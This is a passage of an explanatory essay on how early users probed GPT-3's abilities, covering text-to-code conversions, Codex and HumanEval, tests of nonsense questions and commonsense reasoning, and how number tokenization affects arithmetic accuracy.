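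Other users applied the pair format to notations that programmers find tedious. They turned English into regular expressions (patterns for searching text) and SQL (the standard language for database queries), and descriptions of formulas into LaTeX, which mathematicians use for typesetting. Users can check these outputs, but a single success is weak evidence, and a proper check needs cases that the pattern or query should reject. For example, a regular expression that finds every phone number in a sample may also match order numbers, and an SQL query can run without errors and return the wrong customers.

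Conversions from prose to prose are harder to check. Users had GPT-3 rewrite legal text in plain English, and the novelist Andrew Mayne had it summarise difficult passages for elementary school children. A plain-English version of a contract may read well and still omit an exception. The people who most need the plain version can't read the original well enough to notice the omission. To check it properly, a lawyer has to compare the two texts clause by clause.

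Mayne also had GPT-3 summarise films in emoji. For *The Matrix* it gave a robot and a face with a zipped mouth, and for *The Hunger Games* a bow, a boxing glove, an ear of maize and a trophy. Latitude later gave AI Dungeon players a button that summarised their stories in emoji. These summaries are easy to overrate because they look apt once the reader knows the title. A stricter test would show people only the emoji and ask them to name the film.

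### What OpenAI already knew

OpenAI already knew that GPT-3 could write programs before users discovered it, although none of the benchmarks in its paper tested this ability.

In May 2020, before the API opened, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman demonstrated a language model at Build, Microsoft's annual developer conference. Datamation's *Microsoft moves toward AI that creates offspring* describes it as a massive model that could do "initially unexpected things", including generating code from a comment or description. According to *OpenAI code generation breakthrough*, a blog post of 22 May by dmm (2020), OpenAI had trained the model further on a subset of the code on GitHub. VentureBeat (2020) warned that Microsoft had certainly picked the examples in its part of the presentation and could have recorded everything in advance.

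OpenAI had already shown text-to-code and text-to-table conversion when it launched the API in June, a month before Shameem's post. The launch page advertised "Code Completion", "Natural Language Shell" and "Spreadsheets" among its examples. VentureBeat reported on launch day that the API could complete code from function names and comments. The shell example turned English into commands for Bash, a program that runs typed instructions. Dynamically Typed lists another launch example that turned unstructured text into tables. Users extended both kinds of conversion to notations that OpenAI had not shown, such as JSX and Singer's Figma format.

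OpenAI's researchers described themselves as surprised by their own findings. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) write that their "early investigation of GPT-3" showed it could write simple programs from short descriptions. They call the ability rudimentary, and exciting because no one had explicitly trained GPT-3 to generate code. The New York Times' *A.I. Can Now Write Its Own Computer Code* also reports that the short programs surprised even the researchers who built the system.

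In an interview at the end of June 2021, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said the company had not meant to teach GPT-3 to help with code. He said people spent the next few months trying things out, and he then contacted Nat Friedman, the head of GitHub. During that period, an engineer made a website that could design a button resembling a watermelon. User demonstrations may well have encouraged the partnership with GitHub, but they cannot have started OpenAI's work on code, because Chen and colleagues collected their training data from GitHub in May 2020, when hardly anyone outside the company had access to GPT-3.

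Users made GPT-3's coding ability public and showed that many people wanted it. On 24 November 2020, The New York Times published *Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)*, a headline that listed coding first among the model's skills, though OpenAI had published no score for coding.

### From GPT-3 to Copilot and Codex

The products that followed relied more on further training than on clever prompts. At its Build conference in May 2021, Microsoft announced a feature for Power Apps, its tool for making business software with little programming. Users would describe a rule in ordinary language and get a formula back. API users had demonstrated the same kind of conversion with a few examples in a prompt, but Microsoft fine-tuned GPT-3 for it, according to GeekWire.

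At the end of June, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, introduced Copilot, a tool that reads the code already in a file and suggests new lines as the programmer types. The programmer can accept or ignore them (Tech Brew, 2021). The open file serves as the prompt, so a programmer who writes a comment above an empty function is doing prompt programming, perhaps without knowing it. Friedman said that hundreds of GitHub's developers had been using Copilot all day and that most kept it switched on.

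Copilot ran on Codex, which Chen and colleagues described a week later. OpenAI made Codex by further training GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters on 159 gigabytes of Python files, for 100 billion tokens. The researchers expected GPT-3's knowledge of English to help because the prompts would include English descriptions. To their surprise, models that started from GPT-3 performed no better in the end than models trained on code from scratch, though they learned faster. Codex was descended from GPT-3, as OpenAI often said, but most of its skill came from training on code.

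Codex also used its context window more efficiently than GPT-3, whose tokens suit English prose and encode Python's indentation inefficiently. Chen and colleagues added tokens for runs of spaces and needed about 30% fewer tokens for the same code. OpenAI said in its announcement of the Codex API that the model had a memory of 14 kilobytes for Python code, compared with 4 for GPT-3. Four kilobytes in 2,048 tokens is about two characters per token, so sample code quickly filled a GPT-3 prompt.

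Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot AI Improved, Offered as API* (2021) dates that announcement to 10 August 2021. Developers could then apply to use a model made for conversions like Shameem's. OpenAI has since reused the name Codex for a software engineering agent launched in May 2025, according to a note on the web page for its research paper *Evaluating large language models trained on code* (2021).

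### GPT-3's zero on HumanEval

Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, to test Codex. The prompt for each problem contains the first line of a Python function and a docstring, a short description of what the function should do, often with sample inputs and results. The model writes the rest of the function, which must then pass all of the problem's hidden automated checks, called unit tests. There are 7.7 tests per problem on average. With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 28.8% and GPT-3 solved 0%.

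The researchers also measured how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. They generated $n = 200$ functions for each problem, counted the number $c$ that passed and estimated the chance of a success among $k$ attempts as

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ functions drawn from the 200 are all failures. If 2 of the 200 pass, the estimate is 1% for one attempt and 75% for a hundred. The simpler formula $1-(1-p)^k$, with $p$ set to the observed 1%, would give 63% for a hundred attempts, and on average it underestimates.

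For comparison, the researchers tested GPT-Neo and GPT-J, two openly available base models trained on a text collection that is 8% GitHub code.

| Model | Parameters | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 0.75% | 3.0% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex | 300 million | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |

The abstract attributes the score of zero to "GPT-3", but the results chart labels the model GPT-12B, which has about a fifteenth of the parameters of davinci, the API's default engine. Chen and colleagues write that all the GPT models scored near zero, but they don't give a figure for the largest.

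Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later tested davinci itself in *GPT-Fathom* and also got 0.0% on HumanEval, with no solved examples in the prompt. With three solved examples in the prompt, davinci solved 4.6% of MBPP, another set of short Python problems with unit tests. The examples may have helped, but a later Codex model also scored much higher on MBPP (67.3%) than on HumanEval (24.2%), so the problems or the test conditions were also easier. The two causes cannot be separated without a run of davinci on HumanEval with solved examples.

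Zeros from this suite may be misleading, because a base model can evidently fail to format its answer correctly when it could otherwise pick the right one. Zheng and colleagues have the model write out its answer for a program to read, and they mark the answer wrong if it does not follow the format. Under this rule, davinci scored 22.8% on HellaSwag, slightly worse than guessing among the four endings, although EleutherAI had measured 78.1% by comparing the endings' probabilities.

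Prompt format is a less convincing explanation for GPT-3's low scores on Chen and colleagues' version of HumanEval. GPT-Neo is also a base model, and with only 125 million parameters it solved a few problems from the same prompts on which a GPT-3 model almost a hundred times larger failed. GPT-3 models of similar size to GPT-Neo stayed near zero even with 100 attempts per problem. GPT-3 had most likely seen too little Python to write whole functions reliably, though a better prompt might have added a few points.

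The tasks in the 2020 demonstrations were easier than HumanEval problems. A page with a logo, a search box and two buttons has four parts, and a mistake in one leaves the other three intact. One HumanEval problem is to sum all the odd numbers in even positions of a list. The function must select by position, select by value and add, and a mistake in any step makes the result wrong. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of adding steps, using artificial problems that chain simple text operations such as "convert the string to lowercase". Each additional operation cut Codex's success rate by a factor of two to three, so four more would leave between a sixteenth and an eighty-first of the original rate.

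Selection accounts for more of the gap. A user who keeps trying until the page looks right is selecting by eye, much as the unit tests select by running the code. Allowing 100 attempts per problem instead of one raised the share of problems solved by the 12-billion-parameter Codex from 29% to 72%. Ranking attempts by the model's own probabilities helps much less. A version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of the problems in one attempt and 77.5% when unit tests were used to select from 100. It solved 44.5% when the selection was instead based on the highest average log-probability per token. Ranking by total log-probability, which favours short completions, could do slightly worse than picking at random.

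People also value code that is nearly correct. A programmer who gets a nearly correct page from GPT-3 fixes a tag and is pleased with the time saved, but a function with one wrong comparison fails HumanEval. Code that closely resembles a correct solution may also not work. Chen and colleagues scored Codex's functions by how much of their wording matched a reference solution, and the scores of working and broken functions overlapped heavily. Judging a screenshot of code by its appearance was unreliable for the same reason.

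The same researchers found that a bad prompt can hide an ability Codex has, much as Sabeti's stories had suggested for fiction. When the code in the prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it could otherwise produce, even if the prompt also told it to write correct code. This gap grew with model size. Chen and colleagues distinguish failure at a task the model can do from failure at one it can't. Their evidence suggests that GPT-3 scored zero on HumanEval mostly because it couldn't do the tasks.

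## Reported failures that users tested again

A second team tested GPT-3 on HumanEval and also got a score of zero. But many of the failures that users reported in the summer of 2020 appeared to depend on the prompt. One person would publish a list of questions that GPT-3 got wrong, and another would change the prompt and get sensible answers to similar questions. Some users concluded that no failure could show that GPT-3 lacked an ability.

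### Nonsense questions

On 6 July 2020 the software engineer Kevin Lacker published the blog post *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, in which he asked GPT-3 about everyday facts, trivia and simple logic. He used OpenAI's suggested prompt for questions and answers, and said he had not picked it to prove anything. The prompt contains five factual questions, such as who was president of the United States in 1955, each with a correct answer.

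GPT-3 answered Lacker's trivia questions and most of his everyday questions well, though it answered that a pencil is heavier than a toaster. It also answered questions that have no answer, replying that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When Lacker asked who was president of the United States in 1600, it named Queen Elizabeth I. He concluded that GPT-3 doesn't quite know how to object to a nonsensical question or say that it doesn't know the answer.

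Another possible explanation is the prompt. Every question in it gets a confident answer, so "I don't know" would be an unlikely continuation. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI made a similar point to Lacker on Twitter and wrote a new opening for the prompt, describing a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense. He also added two nonsense questions with that reply, and GPT-3 began to reject nonsense. Lacker links to Cammarata's prompt in his post and says that all his own examples used a single default prompt with no nonsense in it.

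Cammarata had not tried many prompts, so he might have been lucky. Arram Sabeti ran a larger test in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. Sabeti's prompt had Cammarata's opening, eight sensible questions with answers, and five nonsense questions answered "yo be real". He set the temperature to 0 and asked one new question at a time. The table shows how often GPT-3 correctly treated a question as sensible or nonsense, whether or not its answer was true.

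| Kind of question | Example | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts | What is the capital of California? | 10 of 10 |
| Less common or more complicated | Should I worry about the ultraviolet catastrophe? | 8 of 10 |
| Physically impossible acts | Can I walk to Mars? | 6 of 6 |
| Sensible but unknowable | What have I got in my pocket? | 5 of 10 |
| Nonsense | How much does red weigh? | 14 of 15 |

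GPT-3 rejected 14 of the 15 nonsense questions and only 7 of the 36 sensible ones, so it could clearly tell them apart to some degree. It still answered some sensible questions wrongly, including four of the six about physically impossible acts, and said that a person can walk to Mars.

Sabeti's totals slightly overstate how well his original prompt worked, because he counted one question as correct after changing the prompt to fix it. GPT-3 had at first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" Sabeti noticed that both of his examples beginning with "How" were nonsense, added two sensible ones, and got a proper answer.

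He also rewrote some of his nonsense examples as sensible questions. "Where do rocks learn to play piano?" became "Where do people learn to play piano?", and GPT-3 rejected the new version too. It rejected six of the eight rewrites. Sabeti reported these results but left them out of his totals. He also left out five ordinary questions, such as how many eyes a chicken has, all of which GPT-3 answered correctly. Including both sets lowers its score on sensible questions from 81% to 73%. GPT-3's answers evidently depended partly on whether a question shared words with the nonsense in the prompt.

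In 2022 a LessWrong post, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense*, revived the "yo be real" prompt. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, so he wrote meaningful questions that hardly anyone would ask (Davis 2022). He allowed "I don't know" as a third reply, added three examples and published every question he ran with this prompt. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" to a question about whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand, and "I don't know" to one about whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's license. Davis judged that GPT-3 distinguished the three categories better than chance but not reliably, and noted that his sample was very small.

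Lacker's transcript is still a fair record of what GPT-3 did with OpenAI's default prompt, which is what many users would have seen. The general claim that GPT-3 could not recognise nonsense was wrong. Davis's narrower criticism, that it often misjudged unusual questions, fits his own results and Sabeti's rewrites.

### Questions chosen because AI Dungeon failed them

Davis had already taken part in a bigger dispute. On 22 August 2020, he and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, published a critique of GPT-3 in *MIT Technology Review*. They posted a full list of their results online, including how they got them.

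Marcus and Davis explain in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* that OpenAI had refused them access to the API. They wrote short, deliberately difficult passages for GPT-3 to continue and tried them in AI Dungeon. They dropped any passage that the game continued reasonably and kept no record of it. Douglas Summers-Stay, who had API access, ran the rest on GPT-3. He ran nearly every passage twice, once at temperature 0 and once at the settings he preferred for his own work (temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9 and frequency penalty 0.5).

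In one passage, someone absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell it because of a cold, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is wider than the doorway, and the passage stops just before the host decides how to get it through. At temperature 0, GPT-3 had the host cut the door in half with a table saw and remove the top half. At the other settings, it had the host take the table apart, a solution Marcus and Davis accepted.

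Marcus and Davis labelled 71 of the list's 157 tests successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed. They call these numbers "essentially meaningless" because of how they selected the passages and because the list includes near-duplicates. They also discourage using the list as a benchmark.

Branwen claimed that GPT-3 had solved half of the questions that AI Dungeon failed. This is about right as a count of completions, since 71 of 157 (45%) succeeded, or 55% if the flawed ones count as solved. But the results differed greatly by setting. In the first 45 tests on the list, GPT-3 succeeded in 14 of 23 at temperature 0 and in only 2 of 22 at the other settings. For example, one passage describes a child whose mother was in Barcelona and whose father was in Tokyo when the child was born. GPT-3 put the birth in Barcelona at temperature 0 and in Tokyo at the other settings.

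Branwen used the figure of one half to argue that AI Dungeon was a poor substitute for GPT-3, but the figure does not show this, because rerunning only the failures of any noisy test improves the results. Suppose the game and the API had run the same model, and it continued every passage sensibly half the time, at random. The screening would have kept only passages that had failed once, and a second run would have succeeded on about half of them. The game's designer had given good reasons to think the game was a poor substitute, above all that GPT-2 wrote the first reply to any custom prompt.

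Marcus and Davis marked strictly. In one passage, a diner without a spoon tries to drink soup with a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the diner ask a neighbour to share his spoon, which they marked as a failure because no one does that in a restaurant. They also failed completions that began well and then digressed, such as one where the baker moves the potatoes and then finds that someone has stolen the butter. Long completions at higher temperatures have more chances to digress, which probably explains part of the gap between the settings. Marcus and Davis printed every completion with their reasons, so anyone who disagrees can mark the tests again.

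Some of the failures are also hard to interpret. The grape juice passage reads like a story about accidental poisoning, with a drink that looks fine and a drinker who can't smell it. A death is a natural continuation, whatever GPT-3 had learned about grape juice in training. Asking GPT-3 directly whether grape juice is poisonous would help show whether it was wrong about juice or guessing at the plot. The table saw failure is harder to explain as a guess about the plot.

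The list shows that GPT-3 could write absurd continuations of everyday situations, even at temperature 0. We can't tell from it how often this happened, because no one knows how many passages AI Dungeon continued sensibly before Summers-Stay ran the first test.

### Arithmetic in small steps

Lacker had also reported that GPT-3 did poorly on sequences of operations. It wrote a correct line of code to reverse a list, but when he asked it to reverse a list of eight numbers directly, it put them in the wrong order. When he asked what was left in a box after he put in two shoes and a pencil and removed one shoe, its answer omitted the pencil.

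Branwen's explanation is that the network does only a limited amount of work before it produces each token. tra38 repeats this explanation in *Misc. GPT-3 Information*, a user's collection of prompts and advice. A task with many steps may not fit, even if GPT-3 can do each step separately. But if the model writes an intermediate result into the text, it can use that result when it produces the next token. In mid-2020, some users tried to take advantage of this by leading GPT-3 through calculations in conversation.

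One user, KaryoKleptid, set up a dialogue with Holo, a character from an anime series, who worked through a maths problem one step at a time. According to Branwen, GPT-3 failed such a problem when it had to answer immediately but solved it in the dialogue. The conversation shows that GPT-3 could reach a right answer this way, but one success is not enough to estimate how often it would.

Zachary Robertson documented his attempt in more detail in *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, a forum post about using AI Dungeon to add up a list of numbers. He began by asking how to do it recursively, handling one item and then applying the same procedure to the rest. GPT-3's explanations were mostly muddled. It agreed that one should take an item from an empty list, but when Robertson asked how, it said this was impossible. He eventually steered the conversation to a workable plan of splitting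 off the first number, adding it to a running total and repeating.

Robertson then ran two separate sessions of the game. In one, GPT-3 named the first number in a list and wrote out the remaining numbers. In the other, it added a number to the total so far. For the list 9, 3, 4, 5, it produced running totals of 9, 12, 16 and 21, all correct. He regenerated the output twice during this run, when GPT-3 gave no answer.

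GPT-3 did worse with larger numbers. For 455 plus 38, it gave the answer 483, with a statement that it had remembered to carry. Robertson replied that 8 plus 5 is 13 and that the answer should be 493. GPT-3 then got 278 plus 56 and 245 plus 76 right, but for 115 plus 23 it produced a confused explanation about carrying and the answer 1241. Robertson concluded that it "almost learned to carry and then over-fit".

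In the successful run, GPT-3 only removed the first item from short lists and did additions that a young child could do. Robertson decided on the two sessions and moved the results from one to the other. A commenter predicted that the most popular examples would be those in which the human's contribution was hardest to see, though he thought there was only a little of this in Robertson's post.

Another reader pasted the same opening question into AI Dungeon and got a different, less useful reply. Robertson answered that the reader had given up too soon, because a user could respond to a bad reply and teach the model. He also warned that no one was likely to get his exact results without copying his sessions. The post shows that a patient user could get a correct sum out of GPT-3 in steps, but not how often other people would succeed.

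### Branwen's rule

On 17 July 2020 Branwen, who posts on Twitter as Gwern (2020), reminded GPT-3 users that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He wrote that in the overwhelming majority of cases in which GPT-3 had failed him, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked, so "the failure was mine". Sabeti had already written in *GPT-3* that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work.

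The best supported of the rule's several claims is that failure with one prompt does not imply failure with every prompt. Lacker's nonsense questions are a clear case, because a new opening and a few examples in the prompt changed GPT-3's behaviour while its weights stayed the same.

A single completion can also differ from what the model would usually produce. The difference between Summers-Stay's two settings shows how much this can matter.

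A correct answer is good evidence of knowledge only when a tester has ruled out other explanations. The answer may be a lucky guess, something the user put in the prompt, or a passage copied from the training data, like most of the lines in Branwen's Forth Bridge sonnet.

The last claim, that failure can never prove absence, is correct only if "prove" means logical proof, since no one can try every possible prompt. But a thorough search that finds nothing is evidence of absence, and people accept many negative claims on that basis. Suppose someone thinks GPT-3 is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and a careful search finds a working prompt nine times out of ten when the ability exists. If the search fails, the chance that GPT-3 has the ability drops from 50% to about 9%.

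If Branwen really could find a working prompt in the overwhelming majority of cases, his searches were good at detecting abilities, and the rare search that failed should be strong evidence that the model lacked the ability.

### How the rule can mislead

If applied carelessly, the rule makes claims about GPT-3's abilities impossible to refute. In the LessWrong thread *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a user told GPT-3 that all blargs are schminky but not all schminkies are blarg. In GPT-3's continuation, a child asked about the difference, and the reply described a blarg as a hairy man in pink underwear and a schminky as an ugly person with no sense of fashion. The user took this as proof of perfect understanding, then generated several more completions and got "a bunch of nonsense". He concluded that GPT-3 was perfectly capable of sophisticated logic but thought it was supposed to act like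 a dumb human.

He counted the good answer in the model's favor but did not count the bad ones against it, so no set of completions could have changed his mind. Even the good answer is doubtful, because it never says that every blarg is also a schminky. If he was using AI Dungeon's custom mode, as others in the thread were, that answer may have come from GPT-2.

Branwen blamed most failures on four causes: a context window that was too short, a bad prompt, byte-pair encoding, and random sampling. Once a tester had ruled these out, he was willing to consider that language models might not be able to do the task. This makes his position testable in principle. Users could not lengthen GPT-3's context window or replace its tokens, so a failure from either cause left them without a result even if the model had the knowledge to do the task.

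He also compared careless testing of GPT-3 to giving an IQ test to a child who dislikes the examiner. The comparison works for a single hasty test, but even an examiner who has won a child's trust follows fixed instructions and does not keep changing the questions until the child passes.

A user who guides the model may also supply the answer without meaning to. Robertson told GPT-3 outright that 455 plus 38 is 493. A user can also help less visibly by questioning only wrong answers, because the question reveals that the answer was wrong. In the same LessWrong thread, another participant asked a character called Stephen Hawking how many cookies there are on three plates with one cookie each. "Hawking" said eight. GPT-3 then wrote the player's next line as well, correcting the answer to three. The participant took this as a sign that GPT-3 could do more than its first answer showed. That may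 be right, because the correction came from the model rather than the user. But a tester who accepts the right number from either character gives the model two chances to produce it.

One commenter on Robertson's post recommended a method that builds this kind of selection into the prompt. The user writes about four examples, generates answers to a new question until a good one appears, keeps it in the prompt, and repeats this about three times. He found that prompts made this way worked much better than prompts written entirely by the user. That may well be true, but because the user selected the answers in the prompt, only GPT-3's answers to later questions are evidence of what it can do by itself.

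### How often luck looks like ability

Luck is the easiest of these problems to measure. Suppose someone tests a model on ten yes-or-no questions and the model simply guesses. The chance that it gets at least eight right is

$$\frac{\binom{10}{8}+\binom{10}{9}+\binom{10}{10}}{2^{10}}=\frac{45+10+1}{1024}\approx 5.5\%$$

A score of eight or more with one prompt is therefore fairly good evidence of something better than guessing. Now suppose that the tester tries 20 prompts on the same ten questions and reports only the best. If the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one prompt scores eight or more is

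$$1-(1-0.0547)^{20}\approx 67.5\%$$

A model with no ability would then "pass" about two times in three, and the tester would have a prompt that appeared to work. In practice, different prompts tend to produce the same mistakes, so the chance is usually lower than it would be for independent guesses. Researchers began to measure this effect in 2021.

The chance of getting a right answer by luck depends on how many answers are plausible. If a question has a thousand equally plausible answers, 20 guesses include the right one only about 2% of the time. Correct code or a correct four-digit sum is therefore much harder to get by luck than a correct answer to a yes-or-no question. The question about cookies on plates is somewhere in between, because a guesser would only try small numbers.

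Tra38 suggested that GPT-3 needs to be right at least half the time to be useful, since a user can then generate new answers until a correct one appears. This works when the user already knows the answer or can check it, for example by running a program, but otherwise it only gives them more answers to choose from.

Testers usually guard against luck by trying the winning prompt on new questions. If the model is guessing, its chance of getting at least eight out of ten new questions right is again 5.5%, no matter how many prompts the tester tried before. With 100 new questions, its chance of getting 80 or more right is less than one in a billion. Sabeti's test would have been stronger if he had kept the revised prompt and replaced the hard-drive question with new ones.

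Paired questions also help to check whether a correct answer reflects knowledge. Davis asked GPT-3 whether a solar eclipse would be visible in Buffalo on 8 April 2024, and it correctly answered yes. It also answered yes for 7 April, so it would probably have said yes to any nearby date.

New test questions became more important when OpenAI began to change the model. If a published failure has entered the training data, the model may later answer that question correctly without having improved on similar ones. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a blog post, notes that OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors to label data for further training. Its author suspected that the contractors were correcting GPT-3's answers by hand, and set out to retry questions that GPT-3 had got wrong in January.

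*My Bet*, another blog post, addresses this problem by testing a later version of GPT-3 on Marcus's old questions, in exactly the same words, and on a similar new example for each. The post found no sign that OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand. The model now counted trophies and cookies correctly, but when given a story in which the narrator left some keys in a pub and went home, it placed the keys in the narrator's purse.

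### Log-probabilities and the parity test

Log-probabilities offer a more direct check. When Sabeti asked how many bonks are in a quoit, GPT-3 rejected the question with "yo be real". It gave the first token of that reply a probability of 36% and the next most likely token, "A", 17.5%. When Sabeti typed in the "A" himself, GPT-3 went on to claim that a quoit has two bonks. The reply alone gave no sign that the main alternative was an ordinary wrong answer.

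Branwen used the same numbers to look for signs that GPT-3 could answer parity questions, which it seemed unable to do. These questions ask whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. Changing any digit changes the answer, so a rough impression of the string is useless. He put solved examples in the prompt and checked the probabilities of the two possible answers, 0 and 1. The probabilities stayed very close to 50:50 however many examples he added.

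This is much better evidence than a list of wrong answers. A model that guesses is right half the time, so a few completions might look like weak ability or bad luck. If the model had learned even a little from the examples, the probability of the right answer should have risen above one half as he added more of them.

Branwen's test required GPT-3 to give the answer immediately, without writing anything down first. Other users replied on Twitter with prompts in which they told GPT-3 to count the ones or to work through the string in pairs of digits. They reported that it then nearly managed the task, with some mistakes. Branwen's test therefore supports the claim that GPT-3 could not learn from examples to judge parity immediately, but it doesn't show how well GPT-3 could do if it wrote out steps before answering.

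### What would support a claim of inability

A convincing claim that GPT-3 can't do a task has to specify the conditions, because "GPT-3 can't do parity" and "GPT-3 can't do parity in one step" need different evidence. The tester should decide in advance what counts as success. Several people should then write prompts, including plain instructions, solved examples and step-by-step dialogues, and choose the best ones on a set of practice questions. If those prompts do no better than guessing on a large set of new questions, at sensible settings, the failure is unlikely to be due to one person's wording.

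Failure to find a working prompt is stronger evidence that GPT-3 can't do a task if the same people, using the same methods, can find good prompts for tasks of similar difficulty that GPT-3 is known to do. Without that comparison, the failure may just mean that they are bad at writing prompts.

The number of attempts limits what a failed test can show. If GPT-3 fails 100 independent questions that it has almost no chance of guessing, its true success rate with that prompt is probably below 3%, because at 3% it would get at least one right about 95% of the time. This estimate applies only to that prompt and that kind of question. The case that GPT-3 can't do the task would be stronger if the probability it assigned to the correct answer stayed at chance as more examples were added to the prompt.

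A failure is also easier to accept as a real limit when there is an explanation for it. No prompt fixed GPT-3's trouble with rhyme, and one explanation is that its tokens obscure the spelling and sound of words. Marcus and Davis had no comparable explanation for the table saw failure, and they tried only one prompt.

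## Benchmark tasks that users reformatted: arithmetic and word meaning

GPT-3's tokenization may also have been a reason for its poor arithmetic. Users could test this more easily than with rhyme, because they could write the same number in several ways without changing the sum.

### Addition and subtraction in the GPT-3 paper

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 2,000 random examples of each kind of arithmetic problem, written as questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and counted only exact answers as correct.

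| Digits in each number | Addition, no examples | Addition, 50 examples | Subtraction, 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.9% | 100% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 34.2% | 80.4% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 25.5% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 9.3% | 9.9% |

GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. The researchers searched the training data for their three-digit problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, a mistake people also make.

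The drop in accuracy from three digits to four is odd, though, because a child who can add three-digit numbers can add four-digit ones by the same method. Either GPT-3 had no general method, or something about longer numbers kept it from using one.

### How byte-pair encoding splits a number

Byte-pair encoding gives a string of digits its own token if the string was common enough in a sample of text, and breaks other strings into pieces. In *bpe blues +*, the blogger nostalgebraist listed the results for every number up to 9999. 2500 is a single token, but 3500 becomes "35" and "00", and 4500 becomes "4" and "500". The first piece therefore stands for hundreds in 3500 and thousands in 4500, and nothing in the tokens marks the difference. To add 3500 and 4500, GPT-3 has to combine their four tokens into 8000, which is a single token.

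If the user writes the three numbers with commas, as 2,500, 3,500 and 4,500, each splits into its first digit, a comma and "500". The piece before the comma then always gives the thousands, and numbers with the same last three digits end in the same piece.

Adding commas only partly fixes the problem because GPT-3 has no single token for many three-digit strings. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) give the example of 710, which may have its own token while 711 does not. The 711 in 3,711 could still split irregularly, but the comma prevents any token from containing both the thousands and hundreds digits.

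In nostalgebraist's count, 45% of three-digit numbers are single tokens, compared with 2% of four-digit numbers. GPT-3's accuracy also drops between three and four digits. This is only weak evidence that token splits cause the drop, since longer sums also need more steps and appear less often on the web. Nostalgebraist was unsure how much the splits mattered, because the same encoding had looked just as harmful for words, yet GPT-3 handled words very well.

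### Commas in the prompt

Matt Brockman, an API user who later worked for the writing-software company OthersideAI, tested the effect of commas on thousands of sums of different lengths. According to Branwen, commas raised accuracy several-fold, and dollar signs raised it further. In a later tutorial, *1+1=3. Wait, no, 1+1=2. How to have GPT sanity check itself*, Brockman writes that the large GPT-3 model could get over 90% of answers exactly right with commas. He mentions this in passing while discussing four-digit addition, and does not say how many problems or examples he used. OpenAI's figure for four-digit addition was 25.5%. The gap is very large for a change of punctuation, but the prompts may have differed in other ways, so commas may not account for all of it.

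The tutorial is about a different difficulty, which is that people add from right to left but GPT-3 writes its answer from left to right. In 4999 + 3001, the first digit of the answer depends on a carry that starts in the last column. Brockman suspected that this was part of the problem, so he wrote prompts in which a first answer, sometimes wrong, was followed by a check and a correction. He tried them on the smaller open model GPT-J with 100 sums, written without commas. They worked better than ordinary examples, but the best score was only 16%.

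His result with commas indicates that carrying was not GPT-3's main obstacle in four-digit addition. About half of random four-digit sums carry into the thousands place, so a model that ignored the carry would get at most about half right. GPT-3 could evidently anticipate most carries once the numbers had a regular format.

Other users replaced digits with words. Nicholas Hickam, who posted on OpenAI's forum as DutytoDevelop, had read that GPT-3 scored badly on competition mathematics and blamed the format of the problems. He gave it simple algebra problems with the numbers and symbols written as words, and found that it handled larger numbers and made fewer mistakes. His evidence is a few screenshots, with no count of attempts. He also thought GPT-3 misread every number with two or more digits, but the encoding does not split two-digit numbers.

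### Tests on later models

Singh and Strouse ran a controlled test of commas in numbers on the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their tokens are more regular than GPT-3's, since every string of one, two or three digits has its own token. But the tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits starting from the left, whereas commas group digits from the right.

The experiment used 90 addition problems with seven- to nine-digit numbers, eight solved examples in the prompt, and a temperature of 0. Writing the numbers with commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

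One of their problems, 8302080 + 3529456, shows why the direction matters. The tokenizer splits the numbers into 830, 208, 0 and 352, 945, 6, and the answer, 11831536, into 118, 315, 36. Adding the first pieces gives 1182, and a carry from the next pair makes it 1183. The model has to write only 118 as its first token and move the 3 into the second. This shift occurs whenever the answer has more digits than either number. In a larger set of such problems, GPT-3.5 got 8.25% right without commas. When the answer was as long as one of the two numbers, GPT-3.5 did about equally well with and without commas.

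Commas probably helped because they grouped the digits from the right. Singh and Strouse tested two other explanations. One was that people usually write large numbers with commas, but spaces, full stops, dollar signs or hash signs worked about as well. The other was that extra tokens give the model more steps of computation before it finishes the answer, but using separators to group the same numbers from the left added as many tokens and often lowered accuracy. The number of carries in a problem made no visible difference.

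This experiment is strong evidence that how digits are grouped into tokens affects language models' arithmetic. It is less direct evidence about GPT-3, whose tokenizer split numbers irregularly rather than into regular groups starting from the wrong end.

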